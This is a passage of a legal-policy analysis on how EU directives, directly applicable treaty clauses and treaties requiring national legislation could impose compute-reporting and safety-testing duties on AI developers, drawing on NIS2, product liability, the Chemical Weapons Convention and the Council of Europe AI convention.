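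National judges can sometimes narrow the gap. In *Marleasing* (1990), a company asked a Spanish court to annul another company under old Civil Code rules on contracts. A directive that Spain had not transposed listed all the permitted grounds for annulment, and this one was not among them. The Court of Justice told the Spanish judge to interpret national law, as far as possible, in line with the directive. If a state's law already allowed its product-safety authority to demand "all relevant technical information", a judge could read that phrase to include training compute. But judges need a national text to interpret, and they cannot use interpretation to reverse its meaning or create criminal liability.

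The last remedy is to sue the state. In *Francovich* (1991), an insolvent employer owed Italian workers wages, and Italy had not set up the guarantee fund that a directive required. The Court held that a state must compensate people for such a failure if the directive was meant to give them rights, those rights can be identified from its text, and the failure caused their loss.

This remedy would probably not help much with compute reporting, because a duty to report to a regulator gives the public no rights. In *Peter Paul* (2004), savers at a failed German bank claimed damages for poor supervision. The Court held that the EU's banking directives gave savers no right to good supervision, so EU law did not require Germany to compensate them. Someone harmed by an unreported model would face the same argument.

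### A model directive on compute reporting

The following clause is invented, but its structure is typical:

> 1. Member States shall ensure that no developer offers in their territory an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it has reported the model's training compute to a competent authority.
> 2. They shall require developers to report a planned figure at least 30 days before training starts and a final figure within 30 days after it ends.
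> 3. They shall lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties.
> 4. They may adopt stricter rules.
> 5. They shall bring the necessary laws into force by 1 January 2029 and send the texts to the Commission.

Paragraph 1 makes the early report a condition of selling the model, so a developer can't train in secret and say later that it had not yet decided to sell in the EU. The rule is harsh on a company that honestly changes its plans, and a real directive would need an exception for it.

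Two states now transpose the clause. One parliament creates a licensing agency. To sell its model there, the hypothetical developer must apply for a licence 60 days before training, a stricter deadline that paragraph 4 permits. The application must state the number of parameters and training tokens and the location of the data centre. After the run, the developer gives the agency its chip-hour records, and the agency's engineers compare the compute estimate from those records with the one from the parameters and tokens. The agency can fine the company up to 2 per cent of its turnover or withdraw the licence, but it cannot stop the training run, which takes place in a Gulf state.

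The other parliament amends its companies act. The developer must register a branch, and the branch's directors must sign a compute statement and file it at the companies register 30 days before training. An auditor confirms the final compute figure. If the statement is false or missing, the branch may not sell the model and each director faces a fine of up to €50,000.

| | Licensing law | Company law |
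|---|---|---|
| First filing | 60 days before training | 30 days before training |
| Form | Licence application | Statement signed by directors |
| Recipient | AI agency | Companies register |
| Who checks the figure | Agency engineers | A private auditor |
| Who pays the fine | The company | The directors |

The developer has to meet both sets of rules for the same 87-day run, so it must settle its plans in time for the earlier deadline. In one country it needs engineers who can answer the agency's questions, and in the other it needs directors willing to sign and an auditor who can count FLOP.

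The two authorities may also receive different figures for the same model, because the clause does not define training compute. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the main run and another 5 × 10²⁵ on abandoned runs and synthetic training data. If the agency counts all of this and the companies register counts only the main run, the developer truthfully reports 3.5 × 10²⁶ in one state and 3 × 10²⁶ in the other. For a smaller model, with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ in the other work, the licensing law requires a report and the company law does not.

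Both states could plausibly claim to have transposed the clause. The Commission might object that a €50,000 fine will not dissuade a company with billions in turnover. That would be a dispute over incorrect transposition, so any fine on the state would require two judgments.

A better clause would define compute and choose maximum harmonisation, which would rule out the licence. It could also place the developer under the law of one member state. NIS2 does this for some digital companies from outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in a member state and then come under that state's jurisdiction. Under such a clause, the developer would file once instead of up to 27 times, but it could pick the state with the weakest regulator, and the other 26 states would depend on that choice.

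### NIS2 two years after the deadline

The NIS2 Directive is a useful comparison for AI because it places security and incident-reporting duties on companies. States had until 17 October 2024 to transpose it, and only four did so on time, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission sent letters to the other 23 on 28 November 2024 (*Commission calls 23 Member States fully transpose NIS2 Directive*) and reasoned opinions to 19 states on 7 May 2025. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* reported in August 2025 that eleven of the 19 had since transposed the directive. On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred the last four, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the Court of Justice and asked for lump sums and daily penalties.

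The pressure seems to have worked on most governments, but slowly. The Dutch law entered into force on 15 August 2026, five weeks after the referral and 22 months after the deadline. Ireland still had only a draft bill in July, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) put the likely cost at €2.8m plus daily fines.

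The French Senate passed a bill in March 2025, but the National Assembly did not vote on it until 17 November 2026. Alliancy's *NIS 2 : l’Assemblée adopte enfin la loi qui impose la cybersécurité* reports a vote of 464 to 64 and attributes part of the delay to a dispute over encrypted messaging. Senators had added an article to stop the state from requiring back doors in apps such as Signal, and deputies removed it. The two chambers must still agree on a common text. More than 18,000 French organisations will then come under the law, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, aims for full compliance by the end of 2028, four years after the EU's deadline.

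Éric Bothorel, one of the bill's rapporteurs, conceded that an earlier law would probably have made recent cyberattacks less effective. He also said many companies had started preparing without waiting for the law. Some AI developers might do the same, especially if they already publish test results, but the companies that most need a legal duty are the least likely to act without one.

The national systems also differ, as the directive allows. Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) says that about 8,100 Dutch organisations register with and report incidents to a national cybersecurity centre, while different ministries supervise them by sector. French organisations will report to ANSSI. NIS2 at least defines, by sector and size, which companies it covers. Under the first NIS directive, of 2016, each state picked its own operators of essential services, and the results varied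 widely between countries, according to GitLab's *Directive NIS 2*.

States have been slow to transpose other directives besides NIS2. The platform work directive was due on 2 December 2026, but by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had transposed it, and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. On 25 September the Commission sent letters to 18 countries over a single set of electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

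Governments sometimes have a reason to delay transposing a directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some are holding back on the platform work directive in the hope that the EU will weaken it, as it did with its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. A state that legislates on time may also have to change its law again soon. According to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 on 20 January 2026, when several states had not yet transposed the original.

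### Product liability from December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive affects AI developers more directly. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving the maker was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product even if customers only use it online, and that the directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Although the directive does not order anyone to test a model, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, which could include test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

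States must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 states under way and 13 reporting no significant progress.

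The firms disagree about Lithuania. Reed Smith's account is more convincing because it gives the date and number of the act that the Lithuanian parliament passed in June. The November count also omits Germany, whose new law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). That makes at least four of the 27 states. Slovakia and the Netherlands already had bills in parliament in August, so others may have finished since.

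Spain was among the states with no known progress in August, and Eversheds Sutherland still listed it that way in November. If Spain misses the deadline, a person harmed there by a faulty AI product will not be able to rely on the new directive against the developer, for the reason given in *Faccini Dori*. A Spanish judge could perhaps read the word "product" in the existing law to include software, as *Marleasing* suggests. The victim could also sue Spain, with a better chance than in the compute-reporting case, because this directive gives rights to individuals.

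National laws already differ, even though the directive aims at maximum harmonisation. It lets a court presume a defect if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving one. Finland and Sweden have left out "excessive" in their proposals, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this, and a court may have to decide. The directive does let states choose whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Finland excludes that defence, while Germany mostly keeps it.

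Germany's parliament also made third parties subject to disclosure. A German court could therefore order a cloud company to produce records about a developer's model, though the company can refuse to reveal trade secrets. In countries without a similar rule, the claimant would have only the developer's own records.

### Data protection and AI liability

The EU has sometimes replaced a directive with a regulation, as it did for data protection. Member states had until October 1998 to transpose the 1995 directive into national law, but France did not finish until 2004. The Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the directive aimed at "generally complete" harmonisation, but national rules and penalties still differed widely.

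In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing the 1995 Data Protection Directive with a regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It argued that companies working across borders faced conflicting national requirements, and estimated that a single law would save them about €2.3 billion a year. The GDPR's recitals add that the directive had not prevented fragmentation or legal uncertainty, and that different levels of protection could obstruct the flow of data and distort competition. The GDPR also raised the maximum fines. In 2018 Britain's regulator could fine Facebook at most £500,000 for conduct under the old law, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

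The GDPR applied from May 2018, more than six years after the proposal, and replaced most of the national rules. It left some choices to states, such as the age at which a child can consent to online services. National authorities still do most of the enforcement, which the GDPR did not make uniform.

A proposed directive can also fail before any state has to act. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault, where the victim must show that someone was careless. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so that October. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. Fault-based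 claims against developers therefore remain governed by each state's own law.

### Why states still choose directives

Directives remain common because many rules have to fit into existing national laws and institutions. In *Directive*, Riesenhuber and Möslein (2012) call the directive the most important form of EU legislation for private law, which covers subjects such as contracts and employment. Hungary put the new liability rules in its Civil Code and Croatia put them in its law on obligations, where judges already look for such rules. States could likewise give oversight of compute reporting to an authority that already has inspectors and experience, perhaps a telecoms regulator in one country and a cybersecurity agency in another. Some small states may prefer this to creating a new office.

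Directives are also easier for governments to accept, since their parliaments debate and vote on the law that people will have to obey. However, the AI liability proposal was a directive and still found too little support, and the French dispute over encryption shows that a national debate can give a law legitimacy but also delay it by two years.

The drawback for companies is that they have to follow each country's rules separately. Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) advises traders to track environmental-advertising rules market by market, because national laws differ and several states missed the date when the rules were due to apply. A large AI developer can manage that work more easily than a small one.

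The delay matters more for AI than for most products. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022, and nearly four years later French organisations still had no duty under it. In that time the hypothetical developer could have finished 16 consecutive 87-day training runs. A threshold that seemed right at adoption could be badly out of date by the time the last state transposed the directive.

States can also be late in carrying out their part of a regulation. The EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance required states to notify the Commission of their national rules on penalties by January 2025. In July 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against Spain, France and Latvia because they had not notified it of all their rules. Banks in those countries already had duties under the regulation, whereas under a directive they would have had none until the national law passed.

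A directive coordinates national legislation but still requires it. The hypothetical developer would face up to 27 laws that take effect on different dates, each enforced by a national authority or court.

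## Treaty clauses that courts apply directly to companies

A treaty can bind a company without a national statute if courts can apply its clauses directly. Under the 1783 peace treaty between the United States and Britain, British creditors were to face no legal obstacle in collecting prewar debts. Virginia had let debtors there pay the state instead, but in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) the US Supreme Court allowed a British creditor to collect from a Virginia debtor, relying on the treaty itself rather than an act of Congress.

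*A Textual Approach to Treaty Non-Self-Execution* (Ramsey, 2016) contrasts this with another clause of the same treaty, which required Congress to "earnestly recommend" that the states return property taken from loyalists. A court could not carry out that promise, because only Congress could make the recommendation.

### The usual conditions

Courts that apply treaties directly usually ask whether a clause regulates private persons, whether it is precise enough to decide a case, and whether it leaves the state a choice of means. A clause can be precise in one respect and still fail these tests. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide in detail, but its parties promise to "enact" legislation with "effective penalties", so a judge could not tell from the treaty what sentence to impose.

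In *Doe v. Holder* (2014), a Ghanaian drug smuggler who had helped American authorities convict his associates tried to avoid removal to Ghana. He relied on a UN convention against organised crime, under which each state takes "appropriate measures within its means" to give witnesses "effective protection". A federal appeals court rejected his argument because the clause left the choice of measures to the state.

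Courts can sometimes apply a treaty clause directly even if it contains the word "effective". The Paris Convention, which covers patents and trademarks, obliges countries to assure "effective protection against unfair competition", and the same appeals court held in 1956 that the clause is self-executing. *Self-Executing International Intellectual Property Obligations? (2022)* points out that courts are familiar with such standards and that this protection needs no administrative agency. Protecting a witness, by contrast, requires police officers and money.

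Small differences in wording can also matter. Under an 1819 treaty with Spain, land titles in the territory that Spain gave up "shall be ratified and confirmed". In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the Supreme Court read this as a promise of future legislation, so a landowner could not rely on it. Four years later the Court considered the Spanish version, concluded that the treaty had confirmed the titles at once, and applied the clause.

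### Treaty text or national law

Each state's own law determines whether its courts may apply a treaty. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered a library in Hanover to pay for copying scientific articles and based the order directly on the Berne Convention on copyright. A British court could not have done so without a statute, and an American court would first have asked whether the clause was self-executing.

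American scholars disagree about how a court should answer that question. Sloss argues in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* (2012) that judges confuse two issues. International law determines what the treaty obliges the country to do, while the country's constitution and statutes determine which officials must do it. Treaties almost never settle the second issue, because national systems vary too much for negotiators to agree on an answer. Judges who look for the negotiators' intent on that issue therefore rely on a "fictitious intent" of their own making.

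Ramsey gives the treaty's text more weight than Sloss does. He argues that if the text contains a rule that a court can apply, the US Constitution requires judges to apply it, whatever the negotiators intended. Negotiators can choose between a specific rule and a general aim, and they have reason to care about national courts because international ones are often weak. Ramsey and Sloss both look to national law as well as the treaty, and differ mainly over how far the treaty's wording can determine whether courts apply it directly.

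Vázquez (2016), in *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement's Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, rejects a single test for whether courts can apply a treaty directly. He identifies four separate obstacles: the constitution may reserve the subject for legislation, the clause may be too vague or require a policy judgment, the treaty may itself call for legislation, or it may give private persons no right to sue. Intent matters only in deciding whether the treaty calls for legislation, and the relevant intent is normally that shared by the parties, not the wishes of American officials. Since most treaties don't say whether they need legislation, Vázquez favours a presumption that courts can apply them.

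The disagreement would affect the hypothetical American developer if the Senate approved an AI treaty but declared that it was not self-executing. Ramsey argues that a declaration that isn't part of the treaty cannot excuse judges from applying a clear clause, though he acknowledges that courts have treated such declarations as binding. Vázquez accepts that they are valid. In practice, the Senate could probably use a declaration to stop American courts from applying the treaty to the developer, without changing the treaty's text.

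### What made the airline and sales conventions work

The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury caused by an accident on board or during boarding or disembarking. Up to a fixed sum, the airline is liable even if it proves that it was careful. The convention also specifies which countries' courts can hear the claim and gives the claimant two years to sue. A judge therefore has nearly everything needed to decide the case, and no regulator has to act first. Ramsey makes the same point about its predecessor, the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which set out the extent of an airline's liability and where a passenger could sue.

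Under Article 50 of the Montreal Convention, states "shall require their carriers to maintain adequate insurance". The article doesn't set an amount, so a passenger could hardly ask a judge to enforce it directly against an airline. The EU set minimum amounts in a 2004 regulation.

Even the convention's liability rules leave national law to decide who may sue when a passenger dies. Australia's *Civil Aviation Legislation Amendment (1999 Montreal Convention and Other Measures) Act 2008* lets family members who suffered damage benefit from the claim. Dualist states also need a statute, such as Britain's *Carriage by Air Act 1961*, to give the liability rules force in domestic law.

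The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), adopted in 1980, governs many sales between businesses in different countries. It requires the seller to deliver goods that match the contract and lets the buyer claim damages if they don't. In *Delchi Carrier v. Rotorex* (1995), an Italian maker of air conditioners had bought American compressors that cooled less and used more power than the sample. An American appeals court applied the CISG directly and upheld an award of more than $1 million.

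The CISG also contains vague terms, such as the "reasonable time" within which a buyer must report a defect. Judges can work out what that means for fresh fruit or for factory machinery because courts routinely handle contract disputes. Sloss notes that American courts use the doctrine of non-self-execution almost exclusively against private parties who invoke treaties to constrain a government. The doctrine is therefore less likely to block a treaty on claims between private parties.

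Both conventions rely on claimants, such as an injured passenger or a buyer with faulty compressors, who know that something has gone wrong and want compensation. If a developer fails to report a training run, there may be no identifiable victim, and perhaps nobody outside the company will know that the run took place. The CISG also lets the buyer and seller exclude it from their contract, but a treaty on AI safety could not let developers opt out.

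### Intertanko and the EU's test

The EU can itself be a party to a treaty, and its Court of Justice has a separate test for applying one. The leading case is *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2008), usually called *Intertanko* after one of the shipping associations that brought it. The associations challenged a directive requiring states to penalise ship pollution caused by serious negligence.

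The associations argued that the directive was stricter than MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. MARPOL excuses a spill that results from damage to a ship if the crew took reasonable precautions afterwards. This exception does not apply if the owner or master intended to cause damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. The associations also relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

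The Court reviews EU legislation against a treaty only if the treaty binds the EU, its "nature and the broad logic" do not rule out such review, and the relevant clauses are unconditional and sufficiently precise. MARPOL did not bind the EU because only the member states were parties, and they had not transferred all their powers in the field to the EU. The Court therefore would not test the directive against MARPOL, though it would take MARPOL into account when interpreting EU law.

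The law-of-the-sea convention did bind the EU, but the Court held that it mainly balances the interests of states. A shipowner has freedom of navigation only through the state whose flag the ship flies, so the associations could not rely on the convention against the directive. The Court did not rule on the part of the convention on deep-seabed mining, which involves companies more directly.

In *International Air Transport Association & Ors* (2006), the European Court of Justice let airline associations use the Montreal Convention to challenge the EU's passenger-rights regulation, because the EU had approved the convention and its rules on delay were precise enough to apply. The airlines lost because the regulation did not conflict with those rules.

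In both cases, companies invoked a treaty to protect themselves. The Court has also applied an agreement against a private body. In *Simutenkov* (2005), a Russian footballer challenged a Spanish football federation rule limiting the number of players from countries outside the European Economic Area. An agreement with Russia said that the EU and its members "shall ensure" that Russian workers face no discrimination in their working conditions. Despite the words "shall ensure", the Court held that the player could rely on this clause against the federation's rule because the ban on discrimination was clear and complete.

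For an AI treaty to work this way, the EU itself should ratify it, because a treaty ratified only by the member states could end up in the same position as MARPOL. If the EU ratified it and a clause passed the test, courts in all 27 member states could apply that clause as part of EU law, even in a dualist state such as Ireland.

### Two duties, each drafted twice

| Duty | Drafted for states | Drafted for developers |
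|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | "Each Party shall ensure that developers report the compute used to train any AI model above 10²⁶ FLOP." | "A developer that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall report its training compute, calculated under Annex A, to the authority named in Annex B within 14 days after training ends." |
| Safety testing | "Each Party shall ensure that developers carry out an adequate evaluation of each AI model before release." | "A developer shall carry out an adequate evaluation of each AI model before releasing it." |

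The compute clause for states sets a precise threshold but no recipient, deadline or method of calculation. A government could implement it through a licence, a company filing or some other means, so a court would probably leave the matter to the legislature. *Simutenkov* is of little help because a judge can enforce a ban on discrimination just by disregarding the offending rule, whereas a reporting system needs someone to receive the reports.

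The compute clause for developers is much easier to apply. The hypothetical developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold, and a judge could find a breach if no report arrived within 14 days. If a state's courts apply the treaty directly, the duty would begin when the treaty entered into force for that state. In Britain the developer would have no duty until Parliament legislated. Annex B should name authorities that already exist, because a court cannot set up a new one.

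The drafters could also borrow a clause from the UN's convention on its own immunities, which requires a country that joins to be "in a position under its own law to give effect" to it. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), an American appeals court treated these words as evidence that the convention needed no further legislation. A similar clause might encourage judges to apply the AI treaty, though it could not override a national constitution.

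The testing clause for states gives the legislature even more discretion. The version for developers names the company, which removes one problem, but a judge would still have to decide what "adequate" means. *Intertanko* offers some support for vague terms, because the Court accepted "serious negligence" without a definition. But the Court reasoned that every member state's legal system already used the concept, and that national laws would define the offences. Courts have no comparable experience with AI evaluations, and a directly applied treaty would have no national law to fill in the details.

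"Adequate" is also harder for a court to apply before a release than after an accident. A judge asked to block a release must decide how much risk is acceptable and how many more weeks of testing that risk justifies, which looks like a policy judgment. After an accident, the judge can ask a narrower question, such as whether other developers would have tested for the fault that caused the harm. Courts already do this in negligence cases, so the clause may work better in a claim for damages than as a condition of release.

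A more precise clause could require the developer to run tests listed in an annex, have a named outside evaluator repeat them, and publish both sets of results. A judge could check compliance from the documents. But the list could become outdated within months, and a developer could then comply by running tests that revealed little about its newest model.

### Enforcement without a regulator

The main objection to this route is that courts can apply a duty to report or test, but cannot create the means of policing it. Vázquez reports wide agreement that only a statute can make conduct a crime in the United States. Ramsey doubts this and thinks a treaty could suffice if it defined both the offence and the punishment precisely, but he concedes that treaties typically don't specify punishments. In the EU, too, the law must clearly define offences and their penalties.

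Administrative fines raise a similar problem, because an authority generally needs a law that lets it impose them and sets a maximum. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a data centre, and they need funding, which only Congress can appropriate in the United States. A treaty clause alone would therefore require the developer to report but leave nobody able to check the figure it reports.

Civil liability could provide some of the pressure to comply. Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline that accepted a passenger without delivering a ticket lost the right to limit its liability, so failing to provide a document could cost the airline money even without a fine. But the treaty has to spell out the consequence. In *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court let an airline keep its limit of $75,000 per passenger even though it had printed the required notice in type that was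 too small, because the convention attached no such penalty to a defective notice.

An AI treaty could adapt the ticket rule by capping a developer's liability for an accident at, say, €500 million, but only if the developer had reported its compute and published its test results. If an unreported model caused €2 billion of damage, the developer would owe €1.5 billion more than if it had complied. But if the developer put the chance of such an accident at one in a thousand, the expected cost of not reporting would be only €1.5 million, which is little for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The cap would also leave victims of such an accident without full compensation if the developer had complied.

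Loss of market access would put more immediate pressure on a developer. The treaty could make contracts for access to an unreported model unenforceable, so that business customers could refuse to pay. This would have less effect where consumers pay in advance, unless they could also claim refunds. The treaty could instead classify the sale of an unreported model as unfair competition and let rival developers ask a court to stop it. The text should give rivals that right expressly because, as Vázquez points out, a clause may bind a company without letting anyone sue.

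Court orders would also partly resolve the objection about fines, because many legal systems already let judges impose financial penalties on a company that disobeys an order to stop selling a product. The treaty would not need to create that power. Getting evidence would be harder. A rival may suspect that a model exceeded the threshold without knowing how many chips trained it, and a judge is unlikely to order a cloud company to hand over its records on suspicion alone.

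## Treaties that each state must write into its own law

A treaty clause that courts apply directly can require a developer to report, but states still need legislation to hire and pay inspectors. Most treaties that regulate companies therefore require states to pass such laws. Britain usually legislates before it ratifies a treaty, so that it can comply as soon as the treaty binds it. Other states ratify first and legislate later, and their companies have no duty until the legislation takes effect.

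How much such a treaty achieves depends on what it requires national law to contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires criminal penalties and sets exact quantities above which states must declare what their chemical plants make. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, by contrast, lets each state choose how to deal with companies.

### Which chemical plants count

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It could not ban every ingredient, because many have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. States therefore declare where companies make such chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)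 check the declarations.

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents and is the most tightly controlled because these chemicals have very few peaceful uses, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) explains. For the other chemicals, a plant's duties depend on how much it makes in a year:

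| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Phosgene (Schedule 3) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The duty to declare falls on governments. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the rule that "[e]ach State Party shall make annual declarations" about the relevant chemicals and facilities. But a government doesn't know what a private plant produced last year unless the company tells it.

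Article VII of the convention deals with this gap. It requires each state to adopt the necessary measures, especially criminal legislation, and to inform the OPCW of them, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states draft such laws. The criminal law must also cover what the state's citizens do abroad. Each state must set up or choose an office, called a national authority, to deal with the OPCW on its behalf.

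### From the plant to The Hague

Suppose a British plant expects to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year. The company enters the figure in the national authority's secure online database, and the authority forwards it to the OPCW through a separate secure system, according to the UK government. The forecast must reach the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, according to the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Britain sent its forecasts for 2025 on 24 September 2024, more than a month early. After the year ends, the authority has 90 days to declare how much the plant made.

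Because 12 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, the OPCW can send a team to the plant with 48 hours' notice. The inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with its declaration and check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples. The OPCW normally carries out 241 industrial inspections a year, but planned only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025.

A state that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors can arrive 12 hours after notification and that the inspected state cannot refuse them. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No state is known to have requested one, perhaps because the accusing government would suffer politically if inspectors found nothing.

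If a British company hides its chemical production, Britain prosecutes it under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot fine a company. If a state breaks the rules, OPCW members can restrict its rights in the organisation, as they did with Syria, or refer the case to the UN.

### The record on national legislation

Governments have been slow to pass the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that, as of 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had legislation covering all the "initial measures", which include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and controls on chemicals. Another 36 had legislation covering some of them, and 27 had no legislation or had not reported any. All but one of the parties had a national authority.

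The gap is closing slowly. In 2003, about a third of the parties reported laws covering all the key areas, under an older set of criteria. OPCW (2021) counted 118 states with full legislation, and OPCW (2024) counted 128. By 2025 the number had reached 130, a rise of three a year since 2021. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need another 21 years.

These figures may be too high or too low, because they rest on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 states in the last group answered the OPCW's 2025 questionnaire, so some of the 27 may have laws that the OPCW has not seen. The initial measures are only the minimum for a country with no declarable chemical plants. Countries with such plants need further rules, and the OPCW found that some had yet to report any.

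If a country has no chemical industry, its failure to pass the required law may do little harm. The risk is greater for AI because a developer can rent computing power abroad within days, while moving a chemical plant takes years.

Even a country with a large industry and capable ministries can be late in writing a treaty into its law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, almost 18 months later. The Commerce Department took until December 1999 to issue detailed rules, and companies' first declarations were due in March 2000. For nearly three years, the United States had to give the OPCW information about its chemical industry that it had no legal means of collecting in full. During that time, OPCW inspectors were already visiting commercial plants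 in other countries. Britain, by contrast, passed its act in April 1996, a month before it ratified.

The American act also narrowed the treaty duty. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad, although the convention provides for analysis outside the inspected state. The act capped civil penalties at $25,000 for refusing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to keep or file required records. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would take in $5,000 in less than ten seconds. Courts can narrow the law further, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

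### The same steps for compute

A treaty on compute reporting could copy most of this system. The figures in the right-hand column are invented:

| Step | Thiodiglycol | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a declaration | 1 tonne a year | 10²⁵ FLOP per model |
| Threshold for an inspection | 10 tonnes a year | 10²⁶ FLOP per model |
| National law | Makes companies declare, sets penalties | Makes developers declare, sets penalties |
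| Forecast to the international body | 60 days before the year | 60 days before the training run |
| Final figure to the international body | Within 90 days after the year | Within 30 days after the run |
| Inspection | Visit to the plant, with samples | Visit to the data centre, with chip-hour records |

The deadlines are tied to the training run because an annual cycle would be too slow. The hypothetical developer's 87-day run could begin and end between two annual declarations.

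AI developers would be easier to inspect than chemical plants because only a small number of companies train the largest models, while thousands of chemical plants are declarable. An international body could visit each of these companies every year with a much smaller staff than the OPCW needs.

Checking the figures would be harder, however. Traces of a chemical can stay in pipes and tanks after production stops, so a sample can expose a false declaration. Inspectors could not take such a sample from a finished model, so they would depend on company records, which a cheater could alter.

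A chemical plant also stands in one country, whose government can demand its figures. But the hypothetical developer's chips are in a Gulf state, while the staff who know the number of parameters and training tokens work in the United States. If the treaty made only the host state responsible, the Gulf state would have to declare a training run it could not fully describe. Requiring declarations from both states would be better, since the international body could then compare the developer's figure with the data centre's.

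Applying the threshold to each site separately would also let a developer avoid inspection by splitting up a training run. If the developer divided its run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among data centres in four countries, each site would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the inspection threshold, although the whole run is three times the threshold. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total compute used to train the model, and the national authorities have to share their data to calculate that total.

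A compute threshold also goes out of date faster than a chemical one. The amount of phosgene that can kill a person has not changed since 1997, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

Secrecy may be a larger obstacle. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. Chemical companies, however, have accepted OPCW inspectors under strict confidentiality rules. AI developers might accept similar rules for chip-hour records, but they would probably resist showing their training methods to inspectors from rival countries.

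Giving up inspections would also be risky. Wasil and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to the treaty until defectors exposed it.

The chemical system can't serve as a template for safety testing, because an inspector at the ink plant looks for a banned activity and does not judge whether the ink is safe to sell. Under a compute treaty built the same way, governments would learn which models are large, but they would need separate rules on what developers must test and what happens if a model fails.

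### The choice in Article 3 of the AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law mentions testing. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Most of its clauses require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a court would have difficulty applying them without national rules.

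In the Council of Europe (2024) text, Article 3(1)(a) requires a party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other companies, including a developer that sells to the public. A party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

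The second option requires very little legislation. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the convention, the duty to address risks from companies is binding but doesn't necessarily require new laws, and states may use administrative or voluntary measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but if a government followed it and relied on developers' voluntary commitments, the other parties would find it hard to prove a breach.

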